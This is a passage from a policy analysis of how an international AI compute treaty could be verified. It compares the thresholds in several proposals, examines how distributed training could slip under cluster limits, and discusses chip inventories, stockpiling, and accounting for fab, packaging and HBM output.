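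Sponsorship also makes discovery less damaging for the state, which can blame the company, close the site and promise to do better. In the earlier example, the state gained 50 from cheating and lost 100 if discovered. If blaming a company cuts that loss to 60, the verifier needs a chance of discovery above 83 percent, instead of 50 percent, to deter the state. If the loss falls below 50, even certain discovery would not deter it.

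An agreement can limit this by making each state responsible for every covered chip on its territory, whoever owns it. The penalty for a large hidden cluster would then not require proof that the government knew about it. Inspectors could also test the domestic authorities by giving them a specific lead with a deadline, then visiting a random sample of the sites the authorities had cleared. The random sample is essential because a government protecting one large cluster could still raid several small ones.

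## Deciding how much hidden compute can be tolerated

A company that kept 50 H100s in an unregistered server room would violate the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Under two other proposals, the room would be too small to need reporting. So a verifier has to know which agreement it is checking before it can decide how complete a chip count must be and how small a site it must be able to find.

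### From chips to banned training runs

Koopmanschap and Barten have collected the limits in published proposals. Two of them, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre (both 2025), limit the speed of a cluster as well as the size of a training run. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so a limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second corresponds to about 100 H100s.

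| Proposal | Oversight starts above | Cluster banned above | Training run banned above | H100s that could do the banned run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | None listed | 10²⁴ FLOP | About 80 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 79,000 |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10²⁷ FLOP | About 79,000 |

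The last column is each limit divided by the FLOP that one H100 performs in a year, assuming 40 percent use because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. On that assumption, 10,000 H100s running for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 16 H100s running for a year perform about 2 × 10²³, a fifth of the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

The tolerable gap for a single evader with one year thus ranges from 80 to 79,000 chips, or from 0.0004 to 0.4 percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. A good inventory might miss less than 0.4 percent of existing chips, but no inventory could be relied on to miss as little as 0.0004 percent.

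However, a run just above the limit isn't necessarily dangerous. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training a dangerous system would take. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times as much compute as their limit allows. If danger began at 10²⁶ FLOP, an evader would need about 7,900 H100s for a year, and the verifier could miss a few hundred without disaster. Governments would then have to accept violations they can't detect, which may be hard to defend in public.

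A limit on cluster speed adds time for other governments to react if a cluster's owner starts a banned run. The largest cluster that Miotti and colleagues allow would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre's ceiling is ten times higher, so the largest cluster it allows would need less than ten months.

### How distributed training gets around a size limit

In ordinary training, the chips in a data center exchange corrections to the model after every step, over links of 400 gigabits per second or more. Distributed training needs far less traffic. The best-known family of methods, DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training), works as follows:

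1. Each site receives a copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a number of steps, for example 20.
3. Each site calculates how far its copy has moved from the common starting point, compresses that change and sends it to the others.
4. The sites average the changes, apply the average to the model and begin again.

For a model with 160 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, an uncompressed exchange is 320 gigabytes. Sending that over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about seven hours. Compressing it 150-fold cuts the time to about three minutes. Newer versions of the method also let the chips keep training during the transfer.

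Exchanging data less often wastes computation, because the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges and the average of two good solutions can be worse than either. The waste grows with the number of sites. Each site also needs enough memory for a whole copy of the model, so an evader with many small sites ends up training a small model on more data than is efficient. The evader could instead divide one copy among several sites, but those sites would then have to exchange data within each training step.

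Rahman (2026) built a simulator to estimate these losses. The institute behind the draft treaty published the paper, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, in May. Rahman assumes sites of at most 16 H100-equivalents, connections of 100 megabits per second and runs of up to 740 days. The right-hand column below gives the size of an efficient run in a single data center that would produce an equally good model.

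| Training total (FLOP) | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴, the limit of Scher and colleagues | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵, the estimate for GPT-4 | 101 | 1,616 GH200s | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵, as for Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
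| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The 625 sites in the fourth row hold nearly 10,000 H100-equivalents in total. In one building, those chips could do the same training in less than four months, but they would draw at least 10 megawatts and need a cooling plant that analysts could recognize in satellite images. Spread over 625 sites, they would take two years, but each site would probably draw only a few tens of kilowatts, no more than many shops. Internet traffic is also little help in finding the sites. Rahman estimates that a site can operate on less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average upload speed in the United States, and an evader can encrypt the traffic and vary its pattern.

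Training for longer helps an evader as much as dispersing the chips does. About 200 H100s in one place could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 740 days using 8-bit arithmetic, which roughly doubles an H100's speed. They would fit in two containers, which satellites could not pick out, so at this scale splitting up the chips mainly protects the evader from the registration rule. An inspector who finds 200 unregistered chips has found a violation, but the owner of 16 can claim to be doing permitted work.

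The figure of 740 days comes from a formula for the longest training run worth starting:

> Longest useful run = 1 / (growth of hardware efficiency + growth of software efficiency + growth of spending)

Beyond a certain length, a training run would lose out to one that began later with better chips and methods or more money. With growth rates expressed as natural logarithms per year, that limit is about four and a half months at today's pace. Under a treaty, Rahman assumes that hardware still improves by 6 percent a year, software by 50 percent and spending by 3 percent, which raises the limit to 740 days. By slowing progress, a treaty makes slow, small and secret runs worthwhile. A long run also gives inspectors and informants more time to discover it, and Rahman argues that six months would be enough for the evader. Finishing in six months would take more hardware than the table shows,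 because the two-site network would complete only about a third of 10²⁴ FLOP in that time.

The lower rows are much less certain than the upper ones. The largest published run of this type, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. The simulator's main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extends them to as many as 250 times that number. The paper also assumes that the evader has enough good training data, which for the largest networks means tens of trillions of words or word fragments. Its claim that such networks could match current frontier models is hard to reconcile with its own figures. The largest network costs $3.8 billion and produces a model equivalent to an efficient run the size of GPT-4's, but GPT-5 took about three times as much compute by the estimate Rahman cites. The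 claim that a few dozen chips can break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is better supported, because experiments have already come close.

### What a memory limit can and can't close

In April 2026, MIRI announced a change to the draft treaty in response to this work. Owners would also have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Evaders prefer chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed, such as the older A100, because each site can then hold a larger model. Fifty A100s have less combined speed than 16 H100s but 4,000 gigabytes of memory. MIRI reported that the new limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, a month later, repeats the fivefold figure but says the limit would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly 50 percent.

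The change doesn't close the loophole for runs near the treaty's own limit, although MIRI says it does. Each site in the first row's two-site network has 16 H100s, and therefore exactly 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so neither would have to register. The network would still be illegal, since the draft covers chips linked to work on the same job, but an inspector would have to find both sites and prove the link.

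MIRI is confident that someone would expose such an operation partly because it expects tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. The networks in Rahman's table have between 2 and 4,706 sites. Hundreds of sites would give informants and investigators many chances to expose the operation, but two sites might need only a few trusted people. Rahman rates whistleblower programs as highly effective against private groups but weak against states. A chip registry with location checks does better against states, at "medium", but only if it covers nearly all the chips, since 32 missing chips would be enough for the smallest run.

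### A halt or a paced build-up

Scher and colleagues want to stop frontier AI development until it can be made safe, which could take decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) recommends a slower build-up instead. In its scenario, the United States and China move nearly all AI chips into data centers that both can audit. They keep producing chips and gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, so that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 rather than 2030.

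In one branch of the Plan A scenario, China runs a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has some 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of these work on AI research and development, so the hidden project has one chip for every 200 that do such work in the open. At 40 percent use, it could still complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest limit in any of the proposals above, in 58 days. Under the proposal by Miotti and colleagues, a verifier would count that as a failure. Plan A suggests the agreement could survive it, because it regards computing power as a main driver of progress and expects so small a project to fall far behind. According to *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, a project with the 1.5 percent of chips that Plan A expects to remain untraced would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

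China could hide 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute if it started diverting chips a year before the deal and the United States carried out its side competently, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, three times the figure in the covert-project branch, though it does not subtract chips discovered later.

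Plan A compares hidden compute with open compute, whereas Scher and colleagues look at the absolute number of hidden chips. The comparison makes sense as long as the open projects keep advancing and their AI systems can help defend against a hidden rival. In the scenario, however, the open projects pause in the mid-2030s at systems as capable as the best human experts, while researchers work on making more powerful ones safe. A covert project can then close the gap, so the absolute number matters again. Plan A replies that by 2040 lie detectors and methods for auditing AI work without exposing its content would give confidence that no covert project existed. Both would have to become far more reliable than they are now.

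Some readers proposed going beyond a halt by dismantling the chip supply chain. One of the scenario's authors replied that dismantling it might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make hidden chips more valuable. A covert project with 100,000 GPUs gains little when the rest of the world has hundreds of millions. If governments had destroyed most other GPUs, the same project could spend the 2030s improving its algorithms ten- to a hundredfold and come within a few years of automating AI research.

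Dismantling would help against a state that breaks the agreement openly. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a state might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, and they concede that their own draft, which leaves existing chips in use, allows a much faster breakout. Plan A is even more exposed because its stock of chips keeps growing. The critic Tom Davidson calls this stock "dry tinder", because governments could quickly turn it to unrestricted development if the deal broke down. The deal could well break down. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the plan's own estimate of a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement collapses or suffers serious damage within ten years. A government has reason to prefer fewer chips if it mainly fears open collapse, but the build-up if it mainly fears secret cheating.

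### Leaked algorithms and a shrinking tolerance

Plan A's argument also depends on how much a covert project can learn from everyone else. The scenario requires companies to publish their research, so the project would get many new algorithms without having to develop them. One reader asked why it would then need more than ten years to do what the open projects could have done in about one. The authors replied that they had planned for this by having the open projects advance mainly through more compute, which a covert project can't copy. They added that some advances are hard to transfer even when published, such as methods that work only at large scale or large collections of training tasks. But the covert project could also develop algorithms that everyone else has agreed not to pursue. A commenter on *Additional research for Plan A* points out that if a human brain performs about 10¹⁵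 operations per second, an uncertain estimate, 1.5 million H100s already match the raw speed of at least 1.5 million brains. On that view, the covert project lacks only the right algorithm, and its 200-fold disadvantage in chips offers little protection if someone finds it.

Ordinary progress in algorithms reduces the tolerable gap every year, with or without a covert project. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 study's estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, and Rahman still used that figure in 2026 to describe a world without regulation. The estimate covers only the first and largest stage of training, so it leaves out gains from later stages and from letting finished models compute for longer. Computing power per dollar also grows by a factor of about 1.37 each year. Combined with the threefold fall, this makes a given capability about four times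 cheaper every year.

A treaty that restricts research should slow this down. Rahman assumes 50 percent a year, which is a guess made after correspondence with the drafters. That rate implies a 58-fold gain over ten years, within the ten- to hundredfold range that Plan A gives for a covert project. The table shows how a tolerance of 10,000 hidden H100s would change at each rate.

| Years since the start | Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | Efficiency grows threefold a year |
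|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | About 3,000 | 370 |
| 5 | 1,300 | 41 |
| 10 | 170 | Less than 1 |

At the faster rate, even ordinary consumer computers would eventually become a concern, and no count of AI chips could keep an agreement going for a decade. At the slower rate, the verifier has several years to improve its count and search for what it missed. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, according to the 2024 study. A similar discovery would reduce a tolerance of 10,000 chips to about 1,400 with little warning.

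An agreement should therefore state its tolerance for hidden compute together with a date and an assumed rate of progress. Governments might accept 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents today and want the agreement to last five years without new limits. In that case, even if research restrictions hold efficiency gains to 50 percent a year, the opening inventory must miss fewer than about 1,300, which is less than one in 15,000 of the 20.2 million chips.

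## Taking the opening inventory of existing chips

Every public count of AI chips misses far more than one in 15,000. The best count attributes 78 percent of the world's AI computing power to named companies. A verifier would have better evidence, most importantly the sellers' invoices and the right to enter data centers. How complete its inventory could be depends mostly on who sold the chips, how long ago they were sold, and how much warning evaders had.

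### From declarations to racks

In an appendix to their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues describe how governments could find existing chips and bring them under monitoring. Each government has to find every cluster above the draft's limit of 16 H100s on its own territory, including any that small firms have overlooked or concealed. Other governments then have to satisfy themselves that it has neither missed clusters nor hidden them. The work can proceed in five steps:

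1. Owners declare their chips to their government, which shares the declarations with the international verifier.
2. Sellers hand over their sales records for the past few years. They include chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and firms that build chips into servers, such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo.
3. The verifier matches shipments to declarations, preferably by the serial number of each chip.
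4. Inspectors visit sites and check a sample of the chips.
5. Investigators trace shipments that match no declaration, by questioning resellers, technicians and builders and by inspecting suspicious sites.

Officials start with the largest clusters, going to the major data centers on day one to stop anyone from removing chips. Large sites can keep operating where they are if the authorities can secure them. By day 100, the authorities are moving clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into guarded facilities, and international inspectors accompany all major transfers. Clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents can wait until the second year. Scher and colleagues expect this order to secure most chips quickly, because relatively few sites house the vast majority. But the timetable assumes that governments were already tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement. Without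 that tracking, ten days would hardly be enough to trace a shipment through two or three resellers.

Scher and colleagues rate sales records as very useful to foreign verifiers, even for clusters of 16 chips. For domestic authorities, they rate them as only somewhat useful once clusters are as small as 100 chips. "Somewhat useful" seems right for both groups, because small lots are easier to resell and foreign inspectors might see only samples of the records.

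Inspectors need to sample from both the seller's records and the racks. They may discover that a chip is missing when they pick its serial number from the records and ask to see it, and they may discover an unrecorded sale when they pick a chip from a rack and look for it in the records.

If one chip in 15,000 is missing, a random sample of about 45,000, or about 0.2 percent of 20.2 million, has a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the missing chips. Innocent errors are a bigger problem than sample size. If technicians' repairs and typing mistakes had made 1 percent of the entries wrong, the sample would produce about 450 harmless mismatches and three real ones, and investigators would have to work through all of them. A chip that never appeared in the seller's records could not be sampled.

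Real discrepancies can be large. According to Epoch AI, Bloomberg's reporting suggests that Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported from Nvidia. Investigators can use records that the owner doesn't control to trace such chips. C4ADS (2026) combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data to follow restricted chips. Investigators also have to look beyond the technology industry. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the finance company High-Flyer was once among the few large holders of AI chips in China.

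### What the public count can trace

Koopmanschap and Barten give Epoch AI's total as 20.2 million chips, but the unit is probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* measures computing capacity in that unit, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. The total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so 20.2 million a few months later is plausible.

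The unit matters because inspectors count physical chips, which differ in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPUs it makes for Google in the third quarter of 2026, which together had the computing power of 2 million H100s. An inspector who overlooked one of these TPUs would miss the equivalent of 2.5 H100s.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share of total | What a verifier still has to find out |
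|---|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | 78% | Serial numbers and sites |
| Chinese owners as a group | 1.12 million | 5.5% | Names, serial numbers and sites |
| Other owners and unknowns | 3.36 million | 17% | Names for many, serial numbers and sites for all |

Epoch AI estimated these figures from chip companies' revenue, without following individual chips. Its *Methodology* explains that it divides the chips among customers using analysts' estimates, company statements and capital spending. For instance, Epoch AI raised Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue from about 11 to about 13 percent because the lower share did not fit Meta's growing investment. A change of two percentage points amounts to 200,000 H100-equivalents for every 10 million that Nvidia sells. Such estimates give a good idea of how much a company bought, but they are too imprecise to show that it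 had lost or hidden 1,000 chips.

The 3.36 million in the last row should be easier to trace than they look. Some belong to smaller companies that researchers already know about, and the sellers' invoices would name the first buyer of most others, though that buyer may no longer have them. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. These are missing from the Chinese row and are probably counted under other owners.

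A second count by another method can help expose errors like this. Epoch AI has also used customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where chips end up. It found that about 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, including chips that China makes itself, which is almost twice the share in the Chinese row above. On a stock of 20.2 million, the difference amounts to about 900,000 H100-equivalents, and a verifier would have to explain it before accepting China's declaration. The difference doesn't prove that anyone is hiding chips, because the two estimates cover different periods and a chip in China need not have a Chinese owner.

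### Why a known owner is not a known place

Five companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. Their declarations would cover about 13.5 million of the total stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The list of owners is short, but each company has many sites, and American companies often build data centers abroad. Even if the five companies' location records were 99.9 percent accurate, about 13,500 H100-equivalents would not be at their recorded locations, which is about ten times the tolerance of 1,300 worked out earlier.

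The buyer on an invoice may be a server assembler that never runs the chips. Epoch AI notes that chip companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, and the chips may take weeks or months more to reach a working cluster. This delay affects many chips because sales are growing so fast. If sales double every nine months, about 7 percent of the AI computing power ever sold was sold in the past month. For a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, that is about 1.5 million that could be in factories, containers and warehouses on the day of the count. Epoch AI's figures also exclude chips that Nvidia and others have made but not yet sold. An inventory therefore needs a cut-off date, on which sellers, assemblers and shippers each list what they are holding.

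A chip's owner is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Epoch AI counts that computing power under the cloud companies and estimates use separately, as its *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* describes. Other data centers belong to joint ventures. A register should therefore record each chip's serial number, legal owner, operator and site. Otherwise two companies could declare the same chip, or each could assume that the other had declared it.

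### The claim that 98.5 percent can be traced

In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most chips are in giant data centers whose size and power use make them hard to hide. Customer records from firms such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to others.

Tracing 98.5 percent of a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents would leave about 300,000 untraced. Public sources leave about 4.5 million without a named owner, so a verifier would have to find owners for about 93 percent of those and also confirm the 15.7 million that Epoch AI has only estimated. For chips sold by American firms to ordinary companies, complete invoices might well be enough. For chips that a state is trying to hide, the meaning of the 98.5 percent figure depends on which total it is measured against.

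*Introducing Plan A* applies the figure to China's own chips. But the project's range for what China could hide, quoted under *Additional research for Plan A*, is a share of the world's computing power, and its upper end is 1.4 percent. If China had a tenth of the world's computing power, that would be 14 percent of China's total, and the United States could account for only 86 percent of China's chips. At the median estimate of 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents out of about 200 million worldwide, it could account for 92.5 percent.

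The project's team says it is still substantially uncertain about these estimates and that many members had different intuitions. Plan A can tolerate a good deal of error, but a treaty with a fixed limit on training cannot. An inventory that covered 98.5 percent of chips would miss 300,000 H100-equivalents, about 230 times the 1,300 that such a treaty could tolerate.

### Stockpiling before an agreement

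The estimate for China assumes a head start of one year before a deal, and an evader could hold back more computing power in that year than in all the earlier years combined. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the past year accounts for 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold, the past two years for 84 percent and the past three for 94 percent. An evader who started two years ahead and held back the same share of its purchases would end up with only 40 percent more than one who started a year ahead.

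The same growth rate allows a rough check on the project's range. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, about 12 million would be less than a year old. If a tenth of those went to China, it would have received 1.2 million. If it held back one in eight, it would have about 150,000, or 0.75 percent of the world's stock, the same as the project's median. To reach 1.4 percent, China would have to hold back almost a quarter of a year's new chips. Foreign invoices would reveal a gap that large among legally imported chips, so the top of the range is plausible mainly for chips that China makes itself or smuggles in.

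An evader could store new chips in a warehouse, report working chips as scrapped, sell chips to a shell company abroad or leave a domestic factory's output unrecorded. Unplugged chips draw no power and give off no heat, so a verifier can find them only through records, informants or a search of the right warehouse.

The best protection is to begin counting early. If sellers had recorded serial numbers and final customers for three years before an agreement, their records would cover about 94 percent of the stock from the day of sale. Investigators would have to trace the other 6 percent, still about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, through old invoices and resales. Waiting another year at the current pace of growth would make the stock 2.5 times larger, so a tolerance of 1,300 H100-equivalents would mean missing no more than one in 39,000 instead of one in 15,500.

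Early counting also makes it harder to backdate records. Suppose a company claims that it scrapped 5,000 chips two years before the agreement. If it had deposited its equipment list with an outside auditor every quarter, the verifier could check whether the chips were still listed a year after they were supposedly scrapped. A company unwilling to show its list could instead deposit a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the list. A government can lie in its declaration, as Iraq did to nuclear inspectors, and forge the files it controls, but it can't change copies already held abroad.

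Real chip failures make false reports of failure hard to detect. If 5 percent of 20.2 million chips failed each year, owners would report about a million broken chips annually, and an evader could add 10,000 working ones without noticeably changing the total. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, which would also prevent anyone from repairing them. The verifier could also keep each chip on the register until an inspector has seen its remains. But an owner may truly have no remains to show for chips it says failed before the agreement.

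An amnesty would encourage declarations from owners who are hiding chips for reasons other than a plan to break the agreement. A company that bought smuggled chips, for example, might keep quiet about them to avoid prosecution. If it had a few weeks to declare them without penalty, and could do so only by presenting the chips themselves, investigators would have fewer unmatched shipments to trace. Scher and colleagues also propose financial incentives. Governments could buy the chips, or owners could keep them in a monitored facility and perhaps receive subsidized electricity. At about $31,000 per H100, buying 1 percent of a stock of 20.2 million would cost about $6.3 billion. Governments should pay less than the market price, or dealers would buy chips to resell to them. Neither amnesty nor payment would persuade a state to declare chips it wants for a secret project.

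### How long a hidden stock keeps its value

Hidden chips wear out, and their owner can't return them under warranty without revealing their serial numbers. The table shows what happens to a stock of 100,000 hidden H100s, assuming that 10 percent of the remaining chips fail each year. The actual rate would probably be lower for chips in storage and higher for chips running hot in an improvised building. The third column uses Rahman's assumption that software under a treaty becomes 50 percent more efficient each year. In the last column, the world's stock starts at 20.2 million H100-equivalents and grows 2.5-fold a year.

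| Years hidden | H100s still working | H100s needed at the start for the same result | Share of the world's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.50% |
| 1 | 90,000 | 135,000 | 0.18% |
| 2 | 81,000 | 182,000 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 73,000 | 246,000 | 0.02% |

After three years, more than a quarter of the chips have failed, but better software lets the rest train a more capable model than the full stock could at the start. To offset the software gains, a third of the chips would have to fail every year, or two-thirds if efficiency tripled annually, as in an unregulated world. Older chips might not benefit fully, since some new methods need more memory than they have or kinds of arithmetic they don't support. Even so, a verifier can't rely on chip failures to make up for a poor opening inventory.

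Obsolescence offers real protection against hidden chips only if the rest of the world keeps making new chips, as it does in Plan A. The hidden chips' share of the world's computing power then falls from 0.5 percent to 0.02 percent in three years. If governments halted chip production and the declared chips stayed in working order, the hidden share would still be 0.36 percent by then.

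## Monitoring new production: fabs, packaging and high-bandwidth memory

If factories keep making AI chips under an agreement, their output soon matters more than the existing stock. MIRI is confident that inspectors would track effectively all new chips once monitoring is running. It suggests installing cameras in the plants, counting components at each stage of production, and checking that workers dispose of defective parts. Defective parts are the main difficulty, because in a plant where most of the silicon ends up as scrap, an evader only has to report some good chips as defective.

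### From wafer to server

A fab prints many copies of a processor's circuit, called *logic dies*, on a silicon wafer 300 millimeters across. Workers test the dies and cut them apart. Meanwhile, memory makers stack thin memory dies into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging plant then mounts logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS. After a final test, other firms build the finished chips into servers. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and that plants package them about 8 weeks before it ships.

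| Stage | What an inspector can count | How chips could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | Blank wafers in, printed wafers out | Overtime runs, or AI wafers booked as phone wafers |
| Die testing | Good, degraded and failed dies | Working dies reported as scrap |
| Die storage | Sealed lots of unpackaged dies | Dies left out of the opening inventory or removed later |
| Memory supply | HBM stacks delivered, used and returned | Stockpiled, smuggled or salvaged stacks |
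| Packaging and final test | Packages begun, passed and failed | Working chips reported as failures |
| Server assembly | Serial numbers | Chips shipped before anyone registers them |

An overtime run uses blank wafers, chemicals and machine time, so inspectors could look for it in purchase records and in the logs of the lithography machines, which print the circuits. Passing off AI wafers as phone wafers should be hard, because an AI die can be five times the area of a phone die, and a photograph of the wafer would show the difference.

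Unfinished chips are a larger problem, especially in China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged AI chip, compared with about three at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware. At that pace, a line that finishes 60,000 chips a month would have about 480,000 in progress when an agreement starts, none of them with a final serial number yet.

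### Balancing dies, memory and finished chips

Inspectors can check a plant's declared output against what went into it, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. The number of finished chips can't exceed the smaller of two limits:

> Chips from logic dies = usable dies / dies per chip × packaging yield
>
> Chips from memory = HBM stacks / stacks per chip × packaging yield

*Yield* is the share of items that work. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip in 2025, is a convenient example because figures for it are public. It has two logic dies and 128 gigabytes of memory in eight 16-gigabyte stacks. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 of the logic dies. In early 2025, its sources said that SMIC's die yield was 20 percent and that roughly 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging. On those figures, one wafer gives about six finished chips.

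The table applies the figures to a plant that processes 10,000 wafers a month. The second column shows what the plant declares. In the third, its true die yield is 21 percent. In the fourth, its die yield is as declared but its true packaging yield is 80 percent.

| Per month | Declared | Die yield really 21% | Packaging yield really 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies printed | 800,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
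| Usable dies | 160,000 | 168,000 | 160,000 |
| Packages begun | 80,000 | 84,000 | 80,000 |
| HBM stacks used | 640,000 | 672,000 | 640,000 |
| Finished chips | 60,000 | 63,000 | 64,000 |
| Hidden chips | 0 | 3,000 | 4,000 |

If inspectors underestimate die yield by one percentage point, they miss 36,000 chips a year. That is about 22,000 H100-equivalents, at about 0.6 per chip, the average for Huawei's 2026 output in Epoch AI's estimates. To stay below the tolerance of 1,300 H100-equivalents worked out earlier for a five-year agreement, inspectors would have to know the die yield to within 0.06 percentage points.

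Outsiders are nowhere near that. In February 2025 the Financial Times put SMIC's yield on AI chips at about 40 percent, twice the figure from CSIS's sources. In this example, the higher yield would double output to 120,000 chips a month. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work with reduced performance, so part of the disagreement may be over what "defective" means. Nvidia routinely switches off the faulty part of a chip and sells the rest, whereas Huawei's customers have shown little interest in degraded chips. An evader might want them, however, so inspectors should count a die as usable if it can do any useful AI computing, whatever its price.

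Inspectors with access to the scrap can do much better than the yield estimates suggest. In the third column, the plant reports 640,000 failed dies a month, of which 8,000 work. If those 8,000 are still in the scrap bin, retesting 240 dies at random has a 95 percent chance of finding one. If the plant has removed them, the bin is 8,000 dies short. In the fourth column, the plant reports 20,000 failed packages, of which a fifth work, so retesting 14 is enough for the same chance. The plant would have to keep all its rejects until inspectors had sampled them and watched them being destroyed. Inspectors also have to count the wafers at the start of the line, because the plant could refill the bin with bad dies from an unrecorded run.

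### What counting memory adds

Counting memory also helps in the third column's case, because the 8,000 extra dies are useless for this chip without 32,000 extra stacks. If the evader doesn't control the memory maker, it has to explain where it got the extra stacks. Counting doesn't reveal a false packaging yield, because the hidden chips in the fourth column use exactly the declared number of dies and stacks.

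High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a better thing to count than logic wafers because it has few other uses. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. The other dies went mainly into phones, computers and other products, and an inspector counting logic wafers would have to check all of those wafers for misreported AI dies. HBM also made up 63 percent of the four designers' spending on chip components by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they presumably keep careful records of it already.

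The method is weaker if a buyer stockpiled HBM before the agreement, because the buyer can then package chips for years without a new delivery. Smugglers can also disguise stacks as something else. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) describes how firms such as CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that had HBM attached, presumably so that buyers could remove and use the memory. HBM could also be salvaged from failed packages. The 20,000 failed packages reported each month in the example contain 160,000 stacks, and salvaging a quarter of them would supply 5,000 new packages a month.

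The number of stacks per chip can also change. According to reports cited by Epoch AI, Nvidia originally planned a terabyte of memory for its coming Rubin Ultra chip and is considering versions with as little as 192 gigabytes because memory is scarce. The same memory would then supply about five times as many chips. An inspector has to know each product's actual design, and a plant could declare the version with more memory while building the one with less.

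Some AI chips use no HBM. The Ascend 950PR, which Huawei began to mass-produce in early 2026, probably uses memory similar to LPDDR, the kind found in phones. Its memory moves data at 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the HBM version, the 950DT, but the two chips do arithmetic equally fast. Huawei intends the 950PR for reading a user's prompt, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed. Patel and colleagues considered such memory unsuitable for leading language models that learn by generating many answers and being graded on them. An evader could still use these chips for the first stage of training, which generates no answers. Inspectors could not treat a shipment of this memory as a sign of a hidden AI program, because phones use it too.

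### A short list of plants, with one large exception

Outside China, inspectors would have few places to visit.

| Input | Main suppliers in 2026 | What could loosen their hold |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | ASML alone | SMIC makes 7-nanometer-class chips without them |
| Advanced logic dies | TSMC, with about 90 percent | SMIC's expansion and Huawei's own fabs |
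| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | CXMT and the smaller XMC, both Chinese, are starting production |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Intel's alternative, and Chinese packaging firms |

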